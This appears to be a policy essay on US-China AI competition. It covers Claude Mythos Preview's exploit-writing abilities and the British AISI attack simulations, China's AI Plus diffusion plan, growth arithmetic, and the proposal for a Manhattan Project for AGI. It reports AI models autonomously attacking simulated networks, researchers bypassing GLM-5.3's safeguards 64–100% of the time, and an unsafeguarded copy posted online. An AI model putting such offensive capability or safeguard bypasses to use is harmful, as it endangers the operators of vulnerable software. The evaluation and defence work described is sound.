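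## Claude Mythos Preview: what a lead of months was worth

Strict chip controls might add a few months to the American lead over China. How much that is worth depends on what the leader can do in that time, and the best evidence so far comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Governments want this ability for spying and sabotage, and American companies had it first.

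### A model kept from the public

Most software contains flaws that its developers don't know about, and an attacker who finds one can use it until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of these flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly always without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

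Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it shared Mythos with eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million worth of free use. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the people responsible for the software to fix it first. It also needed better safeguards to block dangerous requests, which it planned to test on a less capable model.

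This arrangement lasted six months. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. It moved the Glasswing members into the new programme.

### What the British tests found

Anthropic was describing its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently. The hardest part of the test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

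AISI then received a newer version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten.

These were easy targets in some ways. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms and started with some access already. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, AISI capped the amount of computing each attempt could use, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap.

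In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. In May Anthropic reported that Mythos had gained full control through 21 of them. Only one other model had managed any, and it managed two with the help of specialised software.

### Repairs, and what they cost an attacker

The lead's main documented benefit was defensive. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws.

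Neither number measures how much safer the software became, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it, and a repair protects only the people who install it. No one knows how many flaws are left, but tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released four months after Mythos, suggest that there are many. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, writes that Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported, and found several in the part of a web browser that runs code from websites and others in wireless and graphics drivers.

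Publishing a repair can help attackers for a while, because they can use it to find the flaw on machines whose owners haven't updated. A smaller version of GLM-5.3, given public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, combined the two flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and $20.40 of computing. A head start is therefore worth most to organisations that install updates quickly.

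Over a longer period, AI might still favour the defender. A developer who finds a flaw first can fix it for every user at once, and the attacker then loses an exploit that may have taken months to prepare. But the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The outcome depends on how many of a program's flaws the defender can find and fix with a model, and on whether the attacker's model finds the same ones. If both models find mostly the same flaws, a defender with a few months' head start could fix most of them before the attacker can use them.

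The software that Glasswing's members repaired also runs in China. Linux, for example, runs most of the world's servers, including many Chinese ones. Anthropic therefore gave up some of the offensive advantage of its lead, because an American spy agency could no longer use a flaw against Chinese companies once they had installed the repair. To keep a flaw usable, an agency would have to leave it in American hospitals and banks too. It could keep a few valuable flaws secret and let developers repair the rest, but each one it kept secret would leave Americans exposed if a Chinese model also found it.

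### Spies and Chinese rivals

Less is public about how governments have used Mythos. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing with American officials what Mythos could do in attack and defence, and AISI tested the model for the British government, but neither is operational use. An intelligence agency that had used Mythos to break into a foreign network would keep it secret. If any agency did so, the public record understates what the lead was worth, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

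The best-known Chinese reaction comes from a cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic quoted this in a paper arguing for tighter chip controls, so it may not be typical of Chinese opinion. In July, Xi Jinping spoke against dominance by a single country, but he was talking about AI in general.

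The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, responded more practically. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Zhipu would give a few partners access first and hold back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen noted that Zhipu's wording echoed what Anthropic had said about Glasswing. They also quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay.

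This is some evidence that a leader can influence its rivals by example. But two weeks gives defenders little time to find and fix anything, and once the parameters were public, Zhipu could no longer control who used them. When Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, they succeeded 64 to 100% of the time.

### From weeks to about four months

Anthropic's lead over other American companies was short. AISI dates the big jumps by both Mythos and GPT-5.5 to April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. Anthropic was therefore ahead by weeks on the 32-step attack. It may have stayed ahead longer at writing exploits, but by July the leading American models averaged 20 of the 41 Chrome flaws, about as many as Mythos had managed in May.

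China took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier American ones and found the Chinese models four to seven months behind. In 2025 the gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026) agreed that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

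But neither office had compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos in these results, and AISI warned that its measure couldn't be used to predict how soon a Chinese model would match Mythos's jump. Some people were already calling GLM-5.2 a rival to Mythos in June. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* traces part of the excitement to a test of finding one kind of flaw, in which GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Anthropic's coding tool scored 37% or 28%, depending on how the testers set it up. Those scores are little evidence of how well a model can break into a network.

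Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was a stronger candidate. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), it finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did not gain full control through any of the 41 Chrome flaws.

GLM-5.3 arrived a month later and did much better. In Anthropic's own test on the Chrome flaws, it produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. That difference is too small to mean much, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance.

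| Chinese model | American model with a similar score | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's simulated networks | almost 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32-step attack | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | exploits for Chrome flaws | 4 |

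The first three rows give AISI's findings, and the last two compare scores and announcement dates. Americans may have had the ability before China for somewhat longer than the gaps between announcements, because Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before 7 April. On the other hand, Zhipu also had GLM-5.3 before announcing it.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains part of how Zhipu improved so fast. The company needed more training environments than its engineers could build, so it had AI agents build them. This is a small case of AI helping to improve AI, as expected under premise 2, but here it helped the follower.

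The result for GLM-5.3 also needs some caution. The Chrome flaws were already public, so a model might partly remember how others had exploited them. When the security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had planted in public code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. In Irregular's simulated attacks, based on real incidents, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, and Realtid reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12.

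Chinese models came out ahead in a test in November. The Israeli firm A Security built new websites with hidden flaws, so that no model could have seen them in training, and added some realistic defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's model cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with about $10 to $32 for the American ones. But A Security tested no Anthropic model, and finding flaws in small websites is easier than much of what Mythos did.

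So China seems to have matched Mythos at writing exploits after about four months, at least on one test, while the best American models improved further. A hospital with old software is in danger once an attacker has a model as good as Mythos, even if the newest American model is much better. But a spy agency trying to break into a network that AI has helped defend cares more about whether its own model is ahead.

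AISI's other measure, the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete, gives a rough idea of how much better the leader's models are. Before Mythos, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the models of a country four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, so the difference was probably larger in the spring of 2026.

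### If Beijing had been first

Anthropic thinks the United States narrowly avoided a serious security threat. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used the model to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic says a state that controls such a capability can put it to use "in weeks, not years".

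For hacking, this seems right. An exploit is software, so unlike a drone or an interceptor, it can be ready as soon as somebody writes it. Glasswing's members were using Mythos within weeks. A Chinese agency with four months of sole access would probably have found many flaws in American software that American developers didn't know about. It could have used them to break into power companies or telephone networks, and left itself a way back in after the flaws were fixed. This is good support for premise 4, that a leader can turn its lead into power, and it means a lead of months can be worth having.

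It is still a long way from dominance. Anthropic says that China could have got "further" into American infrastructure, which implies that Chinese hackers are already there, but their access hasn't allowed Beijing to dictate to Washington. Nothing Mythos did shows how a small lead in models becomes military domination, which was Bauschard's question. Defenders could use the same kind of model, and the American companies that had it first used it for defence. An advocate of racing can fairly reply that this was Anthropic's choice, and that Beijing might have chosen differently.

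Anthropic doesn't claim that Mythos could have won the competition outright, and the same paper warns that calling it a race can falsely suggest a finish line. Its account of Mythos is therefore a much stronger argument for the modest aim of denying China an advantage than for an American bid for dominance.

Mythos would support the full argument only if a larger lead made attacks far more reliable. The newer version broke into AISI's undefended network in 60% of its attempts. If a model had the same chance against each of ten networks, it would almost certainly get into at least one, which may be enough for a spy, but its chance of getting into all ten would be about 0.6%. With three tries at each network, that chance would rise to about 52%, provided that a failed try didn't alert anyone. China's nuclear command networks are far better guarded, and an attack on them would have to succeed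 everywhere at once.

The leader's access to the follower's systems would also have to outlast its lead. Once the follower has a similar model, it can search its systems for the flaws and for intruders who used them. A leader that had spent its four months breaking in would then have to act quickly or lose much of the access it had gained, which could push it to attack in a crisis before it was sure of success. A lead of several years would ease that pressure, but only if the leader kept its methods secret and the follower didn't find the intruders anyway.

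The American government would also need to control the lead. In 2026 private companies held it, and they competed with one another and shared their models with customers who wanted to repair software. To use the lead against China, the government would have had to persuade or force Anthropic to keep software flaws secret, and then do the same with OpenAI within weeks.

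## China's AI Plus plan and the case for diffusion

American and Chinese laboratories compete to build the best model, but AI Plus, the Chinese government's flagship AI policy, is mainly about getting people and businesses to use AI. The policy raises two doubts about the race. China may not be racing to AGI, and national power may depend less on having the best model than on diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy, a government and a military.

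### What AI Plus asks for

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published AI Plus on 26 August 2025. It instructed provinces and ministries to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

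It is unclear what these percentages measure. The Chinese text of the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) applies the rate to smart devices, agents "and other applications", so the list of things to count is open-ended. It also doesn't specify whether to count people, companies or machines. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, takes the target to mean adoption within the six fields, while the newsletter Geopolitechs takes it to mean 70% of the population. The plan's smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so on a generous count people could meet much of the target by replacing their old phones. The lack of a fixed measure also makes it easier for the Chongqing Municipal Government to promise 70% a year early, as it does in *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025).

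Some Chinese firms are already using AI. The consultancy IDC estimated that almost half of Chinese industrial firms were using specialised models or agents by mid-2025, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site summarising a Foreign Policy article on AI Plus. The same article mentions a company in Guangdong that saves more than $140,000 a year by checking product quality with a model it trained on camera images. A great many factories would need to save that much before it changed the balance of power.

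AI Plus also calls for new model designs, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, all of which would help a Chinese attempt at AGI. But its two headline targets are for how widely AI is used, and China could meet both with models well behind the frontier.

### What Beijing and its companies want

Chinese state documents give AGI little space. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the mention takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. The plan says China should "explore" paths to AGI. The next sentence, as translated in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, says that practical applications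 should drive improvements in models. Neither sentence gives a date or a budget.

Some analysts think AGI matters much more to Beijing than this suggests. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls it a top priority of the Communist Party's technology planners. A flagship of that effort, according to the paper, is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the backing of the city and the science ministry. CSET's *China’s Advanced AI Research*, an older paper from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that a Chinese state plan sought a "first mover advantage" in AI. The paper takes this to imply that the first mover's lead would keep growing because AI would build better versions of itself, which is premise 2 with China in the lead. These are good reasons to think the Chinese state takes AGI seriously,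 but they fall well short of showing that it has a crash programme.

Others think there is no race. An article in The Wire China argues that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, and that they see today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a view between these positions. His CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), examines China through four "lenses", or interpretations, and concludes that a messy, still-developing mix of all four describes it best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

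The heads of Chinese laboratories are often more direct about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhipu's chief executive has said his company was founded to explore what AGI is, and Moonshot's founder chose its name because he wanted a moonshot mission to reach AGI. American efforts to build AGI also began in companies, and a Chinese laboratory could build it without an official project, so the lack of one proves less than it seems to.

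Spending might be a better guide to priorities than speeches. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of more than $160 billion for each American company. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) reports that the Chinese state is adding a venture fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), but the fund also covers robotics and other new technologies.

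Low spending is ambiguous evidence, because companies can't spend money on chips they aren't allowed to buy. Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 is clearer evidence that it doesn't expect AGI to decide its fate within a few years, since a government that did would probably have taken every good chip it could get.

China may also be pursuing AGI through systems that act in the physical world, such as robots and vehicles, and not only through language models. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese belief that general intelligence could come from such systems. If that is right, putting AI-driven robots in factories serves both diffusion and AGI, and Americans who look only for giant language models could miss the Chinese effort.

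The evidence best fits the view that China's leading laboratories want AGI, while its government mainly wants a strong, useful AI industry. That weakens the claim that American restraint would be pointless because China is already going as fast as it can. But a government that wants AI for its factories could still refuse to pause, and the laboratories have their own reasons to continue. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, therefore goes too far when he calls the belief that China would race on if America slowed down "complete BS".

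### The missile gap

The Foreign Policy article that Minval summarises compares today's fear of a Chinese AGI to the "missile gap". In 1957 the US Air Force predicted, based on what Soviet factories could produce, that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to have. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful. The article argues that Washington may be making a deeper mistake now by judging the competition on the quality of models, while Beijing judges it on how widely people use them.

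Garrison Lovely made a similar comparison in 2024 in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, arguing that officials were again listening to the most hawkish voices and acting on unsupported claims about the adversary.

The missile gap comparison is a strong argument against claims of a secret Chinese AGI project, because the Air Force also inferred what a rival would build from what it could build. It is a weaker argument against worries about Chinese models, which anyone can download and test. The cases also differ because people who believed in the missile gap wrongly thought America was about to fall behind, whereas most advocates of racing accept that America leads and fear losing that lead.

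A mistaken estimate of China's progress would be harder to correct than the missile gap was. Satellite photographs helped to settle the argument over missiles, but chips, data centres, power stations and skilled engineers all have civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove that a secret programme exists. Stokes makes this point in his report, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026). American intelligence has also underestimated a rival, as when it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953. The missile gap is a good reason to check claims about China, but it is no guide to whether the next estimate will be too high or too low.

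### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case for diffusion in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He opposes the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries and profiting from its inventions during the brief period before they spread to everyone else. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes Daniel Drezner's version, in which great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The argument for racing to AGI similarly relies on a short period in which only one country has the technology.

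Ding thinks that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry, work differently. They raise productivity slowly, because businesses have to reorganise around them and train people to use them. The biggest gains come late and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely, which may not be the country that invented it. Most of all, a country needs a large supply of competent engineers, which matters more than having a few brilliant laboratories.

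Ding tests the theory on three periods, which he describes in an interview with ECIPE (2025): the first industrial revolution, the second, and US-Japanese competition in information technology. In the first, he puts more weight on the spread of machinery through many trades than on Britain's famous cotton mills. In the second, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a New Yorker summary quoted by his publisher, but these industries helped make the United States the world's leading economy. In the third, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and semiconductors, the kind of pioneering industries that the leading-sector theory emphasises, but never overtook the United States.

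Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron, and Japan suffered a financial crash. But the cases show that a country can lead in a new industry without becoming dominant, and that the dominant country need not have made most of the inventions.

The theory doesn't imply that China will win. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. If so, AI Plus may be an attempt to fix a Chinese weakness. Some Americans want their country to copy China's focus on applications, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whose view appears in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. But the targets in AI Plus don't prove that the plan works.

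### If AGI does the work of adoption

An advocate of racing can reply that AGI might speed up its own adoption. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to adapt their workplaces to them. Electric motors did little for a factory until engineers had redesigned its layout and workers had learned new routines. AGI could do much of this work by studying how a company operates, rewriting its software, cleaning up its data and training its staff. Thousands of copies could then do the same at other companies. Diffusion that once took decades might take a few years, so the first country to have AGI would also have a head start in using it.

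The obstacles companies currently face give this reply some support. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School found that AI could already automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). He suspects that poor data and untrained employees are to blame. A capable enough AI could help with both. Fuller also expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive. James Manyika of Google thinks AI is more than a general-purpose technology because it is also becoming an "invention machine for inventions", El-Erian reports in *AI’s market path will get bumpier*.

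So far, though, AI needs a lot of help to spread. Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that puts its own engineers inside companies outside the technology industry to get them using AI, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't remove some obstacles. A hospital may need a permit, which AGI could apply for but a regulator would still have to approve. A factory may need new machines, and a manager may not want to hand over decisions.

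If AGI could drive its own adoption, it would also do so for whoever copied it. If China reached AGI seven months after the United States, its companies would start adopting it seven months later, and might then move faster than American companies because they had more suitable machinery. The reply is therefore a good reason to think AGI would matter sooner than electricity did, but a weaker reason to think a lead of a few months would matter.

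### What faster growth would be worth

CNAS proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give one side more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape its operators' control, or have wider political effects. CNAS stresses that a country with AGI wouldn't automatically become dominant. The system would have to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that might sometimes be unworkable.

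Economic growth deserves the most attention because it pays for most other kinds of power. Dario Amodei has predicted that American growth will rise from about 2% a year to between 10% and 15%, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Aschenbrenner expects annual growth in the tens of per cent. If one economy grows at a rate *g* and the other at *h*, the ratio of the first to the second changes by a factor of ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))^*t* in *t* years. The table assumes that China keeps growing at about 5% a year, its recent rate by its own figures, while AGI speeds up the American economy at once. It shows the factor by which the ratio of America's GDP to China's would rise.

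| American growth | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 15% a year | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 2.48 |
| 30% a year | 1.11 | 1.53 | 2.91 | 8.46 |

If China then got AGI and grew equally fast, the ratio of the American economy to China's would stop rising. A two-year lead at 15% growth would raise that ratio by a fifth, from about 1.5 at market exchange rates to about 1.8. That would be a considerable gain, but the present gap doesn't let Washington dictate to Beijing, and China's economy is already larger after adjusting for prices. A six-month lead would barely change the ratio unless growth were extraordinarily fast. Growth alone would bring dominance only if the lead lasted many years or growth were well above Amodei's prediction.

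Growth might also be much lower. The Korea Times article, by an Oxford academic, calls Amodei's prediction an illusion. It says manufacturing, law and banking together make up about 20% of the American economy, so even if AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20%. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points a year. This warning is reasonable for current AI but too strict for AGI, which wouldn't be confined to those industries. The article's case is stronger for construction, hotels and care for children and the elderly, where much of the work is physical and AGI would need robots to do it.

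### Power stations, factories and rare earths

China is ahead in several of the physical resources that AGI would need to turn ideas into output. It added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, after 278 the year before, and its manufacturers can make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Panels on average produce only a fraction of their rated capacity, but that is still a lot of new electricity.

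Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and China made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots, according to the article that Minval summarises. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, which go into the magnets in many electric motors. In *Foreign Policy Futures*, a collection by Manuzzi, Canales and colleagues, Daniela Canales argues that this dominance in processing is a deeper problem for the United States than access to the minerals themselves.

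Advanced chips are the big exception. AGI might get around some shortages by designing motors that need no rare earths or finding a cheaper way to refine them, but someone would still have to build the refinery. An American AGI might design an excellent robot in a day, but the magnets to build it might take months to arrive from China. If physical inputs limit growth, a country that gets AGI second but has more power stations and factories could grow faster than the country that got it first.

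### Influence, control and politics

Diffusion may already matter more than the frontier for influence over information. In mid-September 2026, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, were Chinese. According to the summary in Minval, developers who build on Chinese models also adopt their technical approaches, which helps turn those approaches into industry standards. To have this effect, a model only has to be cheap and good enough, not the best in the world.

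But Beijing can't take an open-weight model back once people have downloaded it. American companies keep more control because they run their best models on their own servers. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide to comply with sudden American export restrictions. The suspension shows that closed models give Washington leverage, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

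CNAS's third mechanism, new military capabilities, depends on the same weapons and timing as Aschenbrenner's case. The fourth, loss of control, is harder to contain when open-weight models spread widely. Within days of the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, someone posted a version without its safeguards. Developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times from the website Hugging Face, and a kill switch in an American data centre would not shut down those copies.

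The political effects of AGI could weaken the country that adopts it fastest. The Harvard Gazette describes a scenario by the economist Doug Elmendorf and two colleagues in which AI would leave about 3 million Americans, or 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time. Gruzer warns that automation could worsen youth unemployment in China before new jobs appear. A country that got AGI first would face these problems first, and its rival could learn from how it handled them. Whether these disadvantages would outweigh the economic gains depends largely on how the government distributes the gains.

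### A race without a finish line

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, thinks "there's no such thing as winning the race", because it has no finish line. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but for most people anything above 100 is irrelevant. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. For the economy as a whole, he thinks how people use AI in their jobs matters much more.

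Mythos fits his exception well, since a few months' lead in hacking was useful. The car comparison is less convincing over the long run, because it depends on most users' needs staying the same. A company satisfied with a model that writes emails might pay a lot for one that could run a factory. Furman himself leaves open whether the laboratories are just building faster cars.

An endless race can also do lasting damage. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that falling behind in AI capabilities, even briefly, could have long-term consequences for a country, so the United States must at least stay ahead. The claim about long-term consequences is plausible, because a state could use a few months' advantage to steal secrets that its victim can never recover. But this risk also supports building better defences and staying roughly level, and doesn't by itself justify rushing to build AGI.

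The former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that there is no single finish line because the United States and China are following different paths. In another *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman want Washington to plan around three open questions: whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, whether catching up will be easy or hard for a follower, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations.

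Being first matters most in the two combinations where progress accelerates and catching up is hard. The United States has little time to spare if China is racing, but could use some of its lead to work on safety if China isn't. In the other six, either progress slows or followers soon catch up, and the spread of AI through the economy matters more. Progress has recently been fast and followers have usually caught up within months, which favours diffusion for now. AI that improved itself could change that by making it much harder to catch up. A government that doesn't know which of the eight situations it is in can still protect its laboratories from theft, build more power stations and teach people to use AI, since these would help in nearly all of them.

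## The Manhattan Project proposal and the threat of sabotage

A government that expects to lose a race for dominance can try harder, but it can also steal the leader's work, sabotage it or go to war. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants the United States to race openly. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but the proposal for a new one to build AGI appeared in a public report that the Chinese government could read.

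### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive field and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a level of ability most researchers would call superintelligence.

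It asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund them. It also asked for the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which makes suppliers fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They had held six public hearings that year, none of them specifically on AGI.

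Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both worked through contracts with industry, and he wanted the same for AGI. When the interviewer asked about loss of control, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. He thus answered a question about premise 7 (whether the winner can control what it builds) with a claim about premise 6 (whose dominance would be worse).

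Kuiken also said the United States should assume that China might surprise it at any time and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. Preparing for surprises is sensible, but this rule would justify a crash programme whatever the evidence showed. A Chinese planner who followed the same rule would have to assume that a secret American project was already under way.

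In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, made a similar proposal in a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The memo calls for several "moonshot" programmes at once, on the grounds that AGI depends on more than hardware and the country can afford more than one attempt. The most concrete is a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, led by a general and overseen by the president's AI adviser. A steering committee would spend six months getting the programmes started, and a national infrastructure bank would help pay for their data centres and power.

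The think tank also wanted the National Security Council to prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" foreign AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States. It recommended security standards to protect American systems from theft and sabotage, but didn't discuss whether the moonshots might provoke an attack.

### What Washington did instead

No public programme of this kind followed. The nearest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its purpose is to use AI to speed up science. That is closer to the case for diffusion than to a race to AGI. Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy will build an AI platform for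 scientists and engineers and set them problems in energy and national security. Officials compared the mission's scale to the Apollo programme but did not say how much it would cost.

The commission's priorities changed too. Its main requests in 2025 included a single agency for export controls and sanctions and a national goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030, according to the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. One priority, on the technology race with China, was classified, so the commission may have repeated its call for an AGI programme in private. In November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), it asked for security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and for proof that chip sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity that America needs. Kuiken, the main supporter of the AGI programme,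 was still on the commission, by then as vice-chair, so the idea had faded for some reason other than his leaving.

### Why a rival might strike first

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford answered the argument behind the commission's proposal on its own terms. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, don't try to show that the case for racing rests on false beliefs. They assume the beliefs are true and work out how a rival that shared them would behave:

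1. Superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. To do this, it must increase military power too fast for others to keep up, and it must overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments care above all about their own survival, and they understand what superintelligence would do. If they didn't, they would have no reason to race.
3. An American project therefore threatens China's survival, whatever the Americans say they intend.
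4. China can't wait until the project succeeds, because by then it would be unable to resist. It has to act earlier.
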